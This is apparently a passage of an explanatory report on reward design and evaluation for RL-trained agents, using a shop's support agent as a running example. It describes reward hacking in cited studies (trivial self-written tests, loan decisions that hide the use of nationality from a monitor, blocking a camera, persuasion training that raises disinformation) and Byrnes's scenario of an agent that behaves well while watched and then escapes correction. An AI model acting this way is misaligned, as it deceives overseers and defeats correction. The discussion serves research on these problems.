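Step-level credit helped most in the household game, where agents often return to the same room with the same objects. It made results slightly worse on search questions, perhaps because agents rarely see exactly the same text in two rollouts. All these tasks finish quickly, so the experiment tests sparse rewards but not long delays.

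The prediction training improved every result in the table. It also lets the policy learn from groups in which every rollout fails, and Lu and colleagues weight it most heavily for those groups. Prediction carries less risk of reward hacking than an extra step reward, because the model only learns to predict the results of the actions it took and gets no reward for choosing actions with predictable results. But an agent can predict what an action will do without knowing whether the customer wants it done.

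### When a step score becomes a new proxy

The points that kept the CoastRunners boat going in circles were step rewards. Basing those rewards on a potential would have removed the incentive, because the boat would have lost whatever it had gained each time it returned to an earlier position. The onion reward in the wholesaler experiment failed for a similar reason, since the scores for individual orders didn't add up to the profit of the whole business.

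A support agent that gets 0.3 for every order lookup will probably learn to look up orders repeatedly. Giving the bonus only once stops the repetition but still rewards pointless lookups. Even a potential causes problems if the developer forgets to return it to zero when a rollout ends. The agent in the earlier example would then keep 0.8 for issuing a refund that the customer didn't need.

A developer can look for errors in the step scores by comparing each rollout's total step score with its outcome. Rollouts that have high step scores but fail show which actions the policy may learn to exploit. But when the outcome takes 90 days, the policy trains on the step scores for that long before the developer can make this comparison.

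## Does switching to real-world outcomes remove the evaluation problem?

A developer who trusts neither graders nor step scores could train only on later real-world outcomes. This takes time and data, but it might be worthwhile if nobody had to judge which rollouts were good anymore. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing programs, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, have prominently argued for this kind of training.

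### The case for grounded rewards

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates a health assistant's advice or a science agent's proposed experiment before anyone has tried it. The rating measures what the expert expects to happen. If the agent finds a strategy that works but that experts underrate, training will steer the agent away from it, so the raters' knowledge limits the agent's performance.

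They would instead use grounded rewards, which are signals from the agent's environment. A health assistant could learn from the user's resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and an agent searching for new materials from measurements of their strength. People can still supply the signal if they report consequences. For example, someone who has eaten a cake knows more about whether it tastes good than an expert who has only read the recipe.

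Silver and Sutton's best evidence comes from mathematics and games, where a proof checker or the rules of the game define success exactly. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. It then reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go without human examples. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that such agents never moved on to open-ended problems with "seemingly ill-defined rewards".

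For those problems they propose a reward that adapts to the user. A neural network reads the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a number. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user's satisfaction then adjusts the network. With φ as the network's parameters and *U* as the user's feedback, the scheme has two levels:

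$$\max_{\phi}\; U(\pi_\phi), \qquad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_\phi(\text{signals})\big]$$

The agent optimises the measured signals, while the reward is adjusted more slowly to optimise what the user reports. A little human feedback could then direct a large amount of learning.

Silver and Sutton give the same answer to worries about misaligned goals, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined AI that uses up the Earth's resources to maximise paperclip production. They say people could change the reward at the first signs of concern, much as they change a target when they see others gaming it. But they admit that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that agents which act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene and may be harder to interpret. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, now pursues the programme with no human data,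 according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital.

### What the switch does remove

Real outcomes remove the errors of a simulated environment. An agent in the simulated wholesaler could learn to exploit a rule that no real restaurant follows. Training with real customers avoids this problem, even though they may be unpredictable.

Switching to real-world outcomes also removes mistakes specific to one grader. A judge may reward the phrase "I have escalated this" every time. If the reward instead depends on whether the ticket stays closed, the phrase helps only when it persuades the customer not to reopen it. The agent can also discover methods that a judge would have marked down, such as asking for a photograph before discussing a damaged parcel.

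Somebody still has to write the code that turns an event into a reward, and both of Cursor's reward hacks exploited that code. Errors can enter in at least six places between the target and the reward, and the shop's support agent could run into all of them.

### From the target to the record

The metric itself can be wrong. For example, the 14-day record counts the customer who gave up over her order number as a success. The best fix is to combine measures that fail in different ways. For a duplicate charge, the shop could require both a closed ticket and a reversed payment in the bank's records. An agent could still meet both requirements by refunding people who weren't owed anything, so the shop also needs a rule for who is owed a refund. Many problems have no end state as clear as a reversed payment, and for those the shop could phone a random sample of customers and ask whether the problem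 is gone.

A sensible metric can still be recorded wrongly. Suppose the agent solves 60% of problems, and every customer with an unsolved problem contacts the shop again. The ticket system links 90% of returning emails to the original ticket, but only 20% of phone calls. If these customers all email, the recorded success rate is 64%. If the agent ends every message with an invitation to call, and they all call, the recorded rate rises to 92%, even though the agent still solves only 60% of problems. These errors are systematic, because the agent's wording affects how many complaints go missing. The shop can match contacts by customer and order instead of by ticket, and check a random sample of "solved" cases against the phone logs.

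An agent can also exploit the date after which outcomes are no longer counted. If it promises a refund within 15 working days, the customer has a reason to wait three weeks, but the ticket counts as solved after two. Similarly, the simulated wholesaler's 90-day quarter could encourage an agent to neglect the following months, unless the final accounts put a value on stock and customer relationships.

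A longer window would catch the false promise but delay every update. The shop could instead draw each ticket's cut-off at random between day 14 and day 60. If customers complain on day 21, the shop would miss the false promise about 15% of the time, and the average wait for a result would grow from 14 to 37 days. An easier fix is to keep the 14-day reward and follow a random sample of closed tickets for several months. The agent would still have an incentive to make false promises, but staff would see what it had learned.

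### Luck mistaken for skill

Suppose the agent starts issuing refunds without checking who is asking, and customers like the speed. One request in 2,000 is fraudulent, and the shop subtracts fraud losses from the reward. A batch of 1,000 unchecked refunds has a 61% chance of containing no fraud, and in a batch without fraud the reckless agent earns a higher reward than the careful one. Over enough batches the fraud losses would correct this, but the shop would lose money in the meantime, and for rarer disasters the correction might come too late to prevent serious harm.

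The fix is to score each decision by its known risk instead of its outcome. If an average fraud costs $400, each unchecked refund should carry a charge of 20 cents, whether or not the customer was honest. A flat prohibition is safer for risks that could ruin the business. Either way, someone has to estimate a danger that does not yet appear in the recorded outcomes, which is the kind of prejudgement Silver and Sutton wanted to avoid.

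Luck affects the choice between finished agents too. Suppose the shop tests 20 versions on 1,000 tickets each, and all of them have a true success rate of 80%. The highest-scoring version will typically look about 2.4 percentage points better than it is, by chance alone. Assigning customers to versions at random keeps one version from getting all the easy cases, and retesting the winner on new tickets removes this inflation from its score.

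### People the metric leaves out

An agent might learn to tell customers with late parcels to report them as lost. The customer gets a refund, the ticket stays closed, and the shop recovers the cost from the courier. All the shop's records improve, but the courier has paid for a parcel it was about to deliver.

The shop could count disputes with couriers and set a limit on them. A limit is safer than a small penalty in the reward, because a large enough gain in closed tickets could outweigh the penalty. But a limit protects only the people someone thought to include. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, point out that companies have weak incentives to look for such harms, since deceptive or harmful messages usually hurt the public rather than the company unless a court holds the company liable.

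They tested what happens when a model is trained to win customers, votes or attention, using two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different biographies chose between them. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played all the people.

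One method trained the model to write the message that the majority preferred. A second also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The table shows the second method's results on 1,024 new items per task. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. A model that hadn't improved would win 50% of the time.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Harmful content before and after training |
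|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation 5.7% → 7.2%; populism 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation 5.1% → 6.4%; populism 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation 1.7% → 4.8%; encouraging unsafe behaviour 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation 7.8% → 5.5%; encouraging unsafe behaviour 1.0% → 1.4% |

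The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful, but one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material, and another raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, which is the strongest result. The sales results are much weaker. Llama's rise in misrepresentation was smaller than the difference between repeated gradings of the same untrained messages, and Qwen hardly sold more than before. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so gaining popularity doesn't always require more falsehood.

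The study's main weakness is its simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by demographic data such as age and income, and the trained models still won more often. Averaged over models and methods, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The harm therefore depended on how the researchers described the audience.

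The gain in persuasion carried over to people. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost the same share as in the simulation. But participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy. El and Zou note that real buyers can look up a product, return it and warn others, which might reduce the deception. They also argue that simulated buyers will become more realistic if people start sending AI agents to shop for them.

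For the seller, a purchase is a real outcome recorded in the accounts, and Silver and Sutton include both sales and likes in their list of grounded signals. They could reply that this audience was only prejudging the product, since nobody had used it, but that is true only from the buyer's side.

### When the agent can influence the record

A support agent with permission to edit tickets could merge a new complaint into an old, closed one. The shop can prevent this by denying the agent access to the system that records its results, but it can't stop the agent from influencing the record through customers, because talking to them is the agent's job.

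Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing the incentive instead. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the method comes from Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so an early action that makes later rewards easier to get becomes more common, whether it did so by honest preparation or by a trick. MONA credits each action only with its own immediate reward *r*<sup>I</sup> and an overseer's approval *r*<sup>A</sup>, which is a forecast of how useful the action will be:

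$$\text{ordinary: } \max_{a}\; r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big] \qquad \text{MONA: } \max_{a}\; r^{I}(s_i,a) + r^{A}(s_i,a)$$

Suppose the support agent's first message can either ask which payment was duplicated or tell the customer that there is no need to reply. An overseer scores the question 0.5 and the brush-off 0.2. The ticket's later score averages 0.6 after the question and 0.95 after the brush-off, because fewer customers write back. Ordinary training adds the overseer's score to the ticket's score, so it favours the brush-off by 1.15 to 1.1. MONA uses only the overseer's score, so it favours the question. Under MONA, the agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer in advance.

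The researchers tested MONA in three artificial settings and compared it with ordinary training on the same rewards. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A judge scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made it easy to write code that passed. Its reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

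In the second setting, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided each case from its summary. The researchers had built the data so that using nationality would raise the score, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the decisions still depended on nationality, although the monitor penalised almost nothing. With MONA, the decisions did not depend on nationality and were about as accurate as possible without that information.

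The third was a small grid in which the agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box in the hole. An agent trained to plan many steps ahead blocked the camera with one box to collect the reward twice, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers added errors to the overseer's forecasts, the agent had to plan several steps ahead to complete the task reliably. There was usually a middle range of planning lengths in which it completed the task without blocking the camera.

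These tests were small, and two of them had only two steps. The researchers had also prompted the coding model to start out as a bad programmer so that training could improve it. Still, the tests show that the same rewards can produce or prevent a scheme, depending on whether training credits earlier actions with later rewards.

MONA's approval must not depend on what happened. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each case and used the result as the approval. The trained model learned to influence the frozen one, so decisions depended on nationality again. Farquhar and colleagues see this as a warning about hindsight feedback, which had made the shopping assistants in Liang's experiments more honest. The two findings are compatible because hindsight exposes a false claim about a television but also rewards any early action that led to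 a good result, including one that corrupted the result.

Even a forecast can bring the problem back if the overseer predicts the wrong thing. An overseer who predicts whether the ticket will be closed on day 14 would approve of the brush-off, so the overseer has to predict whether the message will help the customer.

MONA can also reduce performance. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to experts, and an overseer would probably have rejected it. MONA excludes strategies like that one along with harmful ones, so it keeps the limit on performance that Silver and Sutton want to remove. It also doesn't stop an agent from cheating within a single step, such as by writing code that just returns the expected test answers, and the agent still has an incentive to make each step sound better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems whose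 plans people can no longer follow. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking.

### Byrnes's objection

Silver and Sutton rely on people to notice a bad reward and change it. Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that this safeguard will eventually fail. He agrees that powerful AI will probably come from learning by experience, but he thinks no one knows how to give an agent that learns this way good motives.

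In Byrnes's first examples, which concern the fitness reward, an agent could raise the user's step count by attaching her tracker to a paint shaker, or lengthen her recorded sleep by drugging her. It could also force her to exercise and stop her from switching the agent off. Byrnes admits that these examples simplify the proposal by treating the reward as fixed. A user whose tracker was on a paint shaker would complain, and the second level of the scheme would then adjust the reward.

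The more serious argument is that this adjustment may eventually stop working. Developers currently train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if they dislike the result, and change the reward. Byrnes expects this to work well for some time. But an agent good enough at planning will plan around the developers' intervention, just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It could behave well while people are watching and copy itself elsewhere before they try to change it. Developers might see better demonstrations and higher profits in the meantime, but neither would reveal the problem.

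A second problem remains even if the reward is right. Many agents choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong about a plan unlike any they have tried. The true reward corrects the estimate only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is too late if the plan was to escape or to rewrite the reward.

Silver and Sutton's paper contains a partial answer. They expect an agent to notice when it causes distress and change its behaviour, and they point out that physical experiments take time, which may slow any self-improvement. Their comparison with people who revise each other's targets is also reasonable for ordinary mistakes, but it assumes that the agent accepts the revision. Byrnes objects that a capable agent with the wrong goal would have reason to reject it. Slow outcomes also limit how often anyone can correct the reward.

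Byrnes's argument applies less to today's agents. He says that language models mostly inherit their behaviour from human text, so if a model seems kind, that is some evidence that it is. The behaviour of an agent that learned everything from rewards would not come from human text. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he adds that specification failures will return in such agents because programmers write reward functions in code instead of natural language. Silver and Sutton's adaptive reward would avoid some of these failures, since a network could interpret the user's request. But that network would be a learned grader, and the agent could exploit its mistakes. At the top level, the scheme optimises users' satisfaction, which carries the same risk as the ratings behind OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

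### Judging a model instead of every rollout

A company that trains on outcomes still has to decide whether the new model is better than the old one and safe to release. It can't decide this from the reward, because a higher reward could come from solving more problems or from one of the six errors.

This judgement is easier than scoring rollouts in one respect, because it requires far fewer decisions. If a shop handles 1,000 conversations a day and each takes three minutes to read, reading them all would take 50 hours a day. Before a release, staff could instead read a random sample of 3,000, which would take 150 hours in total. If they found no case of a particular serious harm, they could be about 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, provided they could recognise it and the customers in the sample resembled future ones. They could also randomly assign customers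 to the old or new agent, phone some of them a month later, and ask the courier about disputes. A company that releases a new version every few hours, as Cursor does, has to rely mostly on automated tests.

The judgement also has to cover situations missing from the outcome data. The records may include no fraudster clever enough to fool the agent and no customer in a medical emergency, so testers have to invent such cases. Measurement also can't settle the whole decision. If the new agent solves 3% more problems but makes twice as many false promises, a person has to decide whether that is acceptable.

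When rollouts are scored wrongly, the mistake feeds directly into the policy, and repeated updates can reinforce the behavior that was wrongly rewarded. A mistaken release decision lets one bad model through, but the model wasn't trained to produce that mistake. This protection weakens if the company bases release decisions on the same signal it used as the reward, as OpenAI partly did with GPT-4o. It also weakens if the company keeps retraining a rejected model until it passes, because the release test then becomes a slow reward. The shop should therefore keep some test cases away from the people who adjust the training, and replace those cases once their results have influenced a new version.

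## Can a few real outcomes correct a cheap grader?

A shop that phones some customers before it releases a new agent learns the true result of a small share of conversations. It could also do this during training, while a proxy grader scores every conversation. A rollout with both the grader's score and a known true result is called an anchor sample. A few hundred anchor samples are too few to train on alone, but the developer can use them to find where the grader is wrong and adjust its scores for the other rollouts.

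### Predicting a result instead of waiting for it

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, with agents that write machine-learning programs. The tasks come from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, and a program's true score is the percentile it would have reached on the competition's leaderboard. To find that score, the training system has to run the program for up to 20 minutes on a graphics processor (GPU) reserved for that run. A single GPU can generate many programs at once, so the runs take up most of the GPU time.

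Their method, World Model RL (WMRL), replaces most runs with predictions. An untrained copy of the agent's model reads the task and the program and predicts the result. Each update uses eight tasks with eight rollouts each, and the system also runs about 10% of these groups for real. The predicted score of a rollout τ is

$$\hat r(\tau) = r(\tau) + b(\tau) + \xi(\tau)$$

where *r* is the true score, *b* the predictor's bias and ξ its noise. An error shared by all eight programs in a group cancels out of their advantages. But if the predictor overrates only the programs that use a large neural network, every update pushes the agent towards large networks.

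Yang and colleagues prove that after *T* updates on predicted scores alone, the agent's average score falls short of the best possible score by at most

$$\Big(1-\frac{\gamma\mu}{4}\Big)^{T}\Delta_0 \;+\; \frac{32M^2}{\mu}B^2 \;+\; \frac{4L\gamma}{\mu}V$$

Here Δ₀ is the shortfall before training, γ the size of each update, *B* the largest bias and *V* the variance of the update from one group, which includes the predictor's noise. *L*, *M* and μ are constants that describe the policy and the task. More training reduces the effect of the initial shortfall, and smaller updates reduce the effect of noise. Neither reduces the bias term, which doesn't contain *T* or γ. Unlike noise, bias keeps pushing updates in the same direction, so the policy can settle where the bias cancels the true gradient. The formula gives an upper limit, so a particular bias may do less harm.

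### Adjusting the scores and weighting the updates

WMRL reduces the bias with isotonic regression, which finds the curve that best fits the anchor samples without sloping downwards. Suppose programs with predicted scores of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 have average true scores of 0.10, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.50, with equal numbers of programs at each predicted score. The curve can't fall between 0.6 and 0.7, so it gives both the average, 0.30. A new program with a predicted score of 0.9 then counts as 0.50 in training. The system uses raw predictions until it has 200 anchor samples, and refits the curve after every 64 new ones. If each update runs one group of eight programs for real, the first fit comes after 25 updates and the second comes eight updates later.

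To reduce the noise, WMRL gives more weight to the groups it has run. The lowest-variance average of two independent estimates weights each by the inverse of its variance. If the variances are 1 and 2, the weights are two-thirds and one-third, and the average has a variance of 0.67, lower than either. For training, this gives

$$\hat g = \frac{\rho\, g_{\text{real}} + g_{\text{pred}}}{\rho\, n_{\text{real}} + n_{\text{pred}}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{V_{\text{pred}}}{V_{\text{real}}}$$

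where each *g* is the sum of the updates from one kind of group and each *n* is the number of such groups. The system estimates ρ from the squared difference between adjusted and true scores on recent anchor samples. It starts at 2 after a warm-up period and rises if the predictions get worse, up to a limit of 4.

Yang and colleagues argue that training therefore falls back on real results when predictions fail. But if one group in eight has real results, the limit of 4 gives that group only 36% of the total weight. The curve probably provides more of the protection. If predictions contain no information, the curve becomes flat, so all the adjusted scores in a group are equal and their advantages are zero.

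### What the correction achieved

The table shows average percentiles for a 9-billion-parameter agent. DSBench is a separate collection of data-science tasks, also from Kaggle. All the mixtures use the same proportion of real runs.

| Training signal | 14 held-out competitions | DSBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 23.9 | – |
| Real runs only | 18.8 | 31.2 | 1,174 |
| Predictions only | 16.1 | 28.0 | 330 |
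| Mixture, uncorrected | 16.8 | 29.5 | – |
| Mixture, weighting only | 18.0 | 31.2 | – |
| Mixture, adjusted scores only | 19.4 | 31.7 | – |
| Mixture, both corrections | 21.6 | 32.8 | 349 |

Adding real results to the predictions helped little until the researchers used those results to correct the remaining predictions. Adjusting the scores helped more than weighting, as expected from the formula, because small updates already limit the effect of noise.

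The corrected mixture also beat training on real runs alone. The theory doesn't explain this, since it shows only that the method approaches the same optimum. A smaller, 4-billion-parameter agent showed the same pattern, scoring 16.4 against 15.2. This makes luck a less likely explanation, but Yang and colleagues report no repeated training runs. It is safer to conclude that the corrections recovered the performance lost by using predictions, with less than a third of the computing.

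They also tested the method on a simulated robot arm. After the model learned from demonstrations, it completed 37.4% of its tasks. Another model, Robometer, estimated progress from eight video frames of each attempt, while the simulator recorded only whether the attempt succeeded. Further training raised the completion rate to 38.3% using final success alone, 39.2% using estimated progress alone, and 41.2% using the corrected combination. The differences are small, but they suggest that combining a sparse true result with a frequent estimate can work better than using either alone.

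### Where the guarantee stops

The proof that WMRL removes the bias assumes that performance changes smoothly with the policy's parameters and that the gradient stays large wherever performance is well below its best. Sparse rewards can violate the second assumption. The proof also assumes that the noise is independent between rollouts, that the anchor samples cover every level of true score, and that the predictor's average score rises with each level.

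The most restrictive condition is that the bias depends only on the true score, so two equally good programs must get the same predicted score on average, whatever they look like. If all the conditions hold, the remaining bias shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of updates. To fit the curve, the proof averages the predictions at each true score and inverts the resulting curve, while the training system estimates the true score from the prediction. These methods give different curves when the predictions are noisy.

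A judge that overrates warm apologies breaks the condition on bias. In the duplicate-charge example, the judge's scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 correspond to true results of 1, 1, 1 and 0, with the empty promise last. The best curve that never slopes downwards is flat at 0.75, so every advantage becomes zero. The correction removes the reward for empty promises but can't penalise them. Such a curve also couldn't separate an honest reply from a false one if both scored 0.9, because its only input is the score.

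Survey statisticians have a correction that works for any kind of bias, provided that chance decides which rollouts become anchor samples. If each rollout has a probability *p* of getting a true score, the reward is

$$\tilde r = \hat r + \frac{z}{p}\,(r - \hat r)$$

where *z* is 1 for an anchor sample and 0 otherwise. With *p* = 0.1, the empty promise earns 0.9 nine times out of ten and −8.1 once, which averages to its true score of 0. The curt refund earns 0.6 or 4.6, which averages to 1. The average is right even if the judge is terrible, but such large swings can destabilise training. The swings shrink as the cheap score gets closer to the true one, so it is still worth improving the grader.

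WMRL's "true" score itself comes from a grader. A high Kaggle percentile doesn't show that anyone needs the program or that it would work on next year's data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that winning solutions to old competitions may be in the models' training text. Their corrections bring the predictions closer to the leaderboard, but don't close any gap between the leaderboard and useful research. The longest wait was only 20 minutes, so the experiment doesn't test anchor samples that arrive months later.

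### Surrogate outcomes

Medical researchers have long had to judge slow outcomes by faster ones. A trial that counts strokes can take years, so researchers may measure blood pressure instead, as a surrogate outcome. In 1989 Prentice proposed a criterion for when this is safe. Once you know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received must tell you nothing more about the final outcome:

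$$A \perp Y \mid S$$

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) divides the criterion into two requirements. The treatment *A* must affect the final outcome *Y* only through the surrogate *S*, and nothing unmeasured may influence both *S* and *Y*. The second requirement fails in the shop if loyal customers give higher ratings and also stay longer, whatever the agent does. Ratings would then predict loyalty, but an agent that raised ratings might not retain any more customers.

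One surrogate rarely captures the whole effect of a treatment, so Athey and co-authors combine several into a surrogate index. They use old records to predict the outcome from short-term measures *S* and each person's characteristics *X*:

$$\mu(S, X) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S, X\,]$$

The estimated effect of a new treatment is the difference in average index between people who received it and people who didn't. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. First, the comparison must be fair, as it is when the treatment is assigned at random. Second, Prentice's criterion must hold for the combined measures. Third, the short-term measures must still relate to the outcome as they did in the old records.

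An index for the shop could include the judge's score, repeat contact within 48 hours and whether the bank shows a refund. Unlike WMRL's curve, it could distinguish a real refund from an empty promise when the judge gives both the same score. Companies often use a simpler method, the "autosurrogate", which is described in *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice. This method uses the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-run effect.

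*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) checked an index against 18 months of actual revenue. With more than a month of data, the index's estimates of a treatment's effect were indistinguishable from those based on the full 18 months. But choosing whom to treat by maximising revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. The index used the same early data better because it had learned which early signs predict later revenue.

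An index can still get the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose the shop fits an index to the old agent's customers, using their ratings to predict who will still be buying after a year. The new agent earns better ratings, partly by making promises the shop doesn't keep. The index could then predict that more customers will stay when fewer actually will.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
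| Customers who give a good rating | 50% | 70% |
| Share of them still buying after a year | 80% | 60% |
| Share of other customers still buying | 40% | 30% |
| All customers still buying | 60% | 51% |

The index predicts that 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68% of the new agent's customers will stay, a gain of eight percentage points. Only 51% stay, a loss of nine points. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It is easy to miss because satisfied customers stay more often than dissatisfied ones under both agents. Prentice's criterion fails because satisfied customers are less likely to stay under the new agent than under the old one.

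This failure is more likely in reinforcement learning than in a drug trial, because training keeps selecting whatever raises the surrogate. But a small anchor sample can expose a large error. If the shop followed 100 randomly chosen customers of the new agent for a year, the result would typically be off by about five percentage points due to chance, so the shop could easily tell 51% from 68%.

### Meta's advertising model

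Meta has trained a language model on a surrogate learned from real behaviour. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, which suggests alternative wordings for an advertiser's text. Advertisers had often tested several texts with the same image and audience, so Meta could compare the texts' click-through rates (the share of views that led to a click). The researchers trained a reward model to predict which text in a pair had the higher rate, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They added a length penalty because the model tended to write overlong ads.

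In a ten-week randomised test in 2024, 34,849 US advertisers got either AdLlama or a model trained to imitate selected ads. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The p-value was 0.03, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, averaging 19.9 instead of 16.8. Facebook favours the variations that perform best, so some of the extra clicks may have come from having more texts to choose from.

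This is good evidence that a reward model fitted to past outcomes can improve the same outcome in live use. It is weaker evidence of value to advertisers, who mostly want sales. Jiang and colleagues chose clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal, and they report no effect on purchases. They also trained the model only once, on old data. After several rounds of training, the model might produce wordings the reward model overrates, and only new click data would reveal them.

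### Updating the grader from expert judgements

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tests how many expert judgements are needed to keep a grader useful through several rounds. Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan research experiments. A copy of the same small model acted as the cheap grader, and a much stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert.

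Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 judgements. The table shows how much of that improvement other methods achieved and how many times fewer judgements they used.

| Grader | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| New grading instructions after each round | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer | About 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Retrained on few judgements | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
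| Retrained on more judgements | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Retraining the grader worked much better than giving it new instructions. For the research plans, new instructions did no better than leaving the grader unchanged. For the stories, the version of retraining that used the fewest judgements began with 3,000 and added 1,500 after every 500 training steps.

When the researchers trained the story grader only on the expert's numerical scores, over-optimisation began within 200 steps of every update. It took much longer to begin when they trained the grader on the same number of full written judgements, which included the expert's reasons. This is a problem for using real outcomes as anchor samples, because a closed ticket or a lost customer usually comes without an explanation, though a follow-up call could supply one. Ye and Benton used each method only once or twice, and real experts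 may disagree more than a single language model does.

### Testing the grader's favourites

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose anchor samples from the rollouts that the cheap grader scores highest. Their method, LM2LM, trains Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to how small language models learn, such as a different optimiser. Testing a proposal means training a model, and the researchers estimate that testing all 25,600 proposals in a typical run would cost over $16 million. GPT-6 Sol therefore predicts each proposal's effect instead, using 100 real results in its prompt as evidence.

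At three points during training, the system tests 31 to 38 of the current policy's highest-rated proposals and adds the results to the prompt, for a total of 200 real tests. These proposals are worth testing because training is about to reinforce them. They are also the most likely to be overrated, since a high rating can come from either a good proposal or a large prediction error.

The researchers measured the average improvement on new tasks in thousandths of a bit per byte, a unit of how well a model predicts text. LM2LM achieved 17.06. The improvement was 10.84 when the system instead tested a random selection of the current policy's proposals, and 14.76 with 100 extra random results collected before training and no later updates.

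Lin and colleagues also kept one predictor on its original 100 results for 128 steps. The cosine similarity between its predicted advantages and the real ones, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, fell from 0.69 to −0.42. By then, 55% of the proposals it reinforced were worse than their group's average. With updated results, that share stayed between 30% and 36% at the reported steps. The two policies had learned different habits, so the researchers also tested both sets of results on identical proposals. At step 96, the predictor ranked 46% of pairs correctly with the original results and 61% with the updated ones.

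The original predictor overrated, for example, a change to the amount of text per training update in a family of models called NanoChat. Without new evidence, the share of NanoChat proposals with this change rose from 30% to 79%. In LM2LM, the first round of tests included seven such proposals, and five made the model worse. The predictor then began to penalise the change, and by step 64 its share had fallen to 8%.

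Real results can also be misleading. In one randomly selected test, a change to OLMo, another model family, gave a 1.43% improvement. The predictor began to reward that change, which eventually appeared in 53% of the proposals for new OLMo tasks, where it made performance worse on average. A single result can be due to luck or hold only in one setting, and a policy trained on the prediction will propose the same change many times.

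The overall gain also depends heavily on one model family, Qwen3. Without it, LM2LM's average falls to 4.42, still ahead of the best alternative at 3.09. On NanoChat, LM2LM's proposals made performance slightly worse on average, while GPT-6 Sol with 300 real results improved it slightly.

### Choosing and using anchor samples

Ye and Benton found no benefit from choosing samples on which the grader was uncertain or disagreed with the expert, while LM2LM gained a lot from choosing the highest-rated samples. These results are compatible, because samples with high uncertainty or disagreement don't necessarily show the behavior that training is about to reinforce. Ye and Benton also measured only how well the resulting grader agreed with the expert, and did not train a policy with each selection method.

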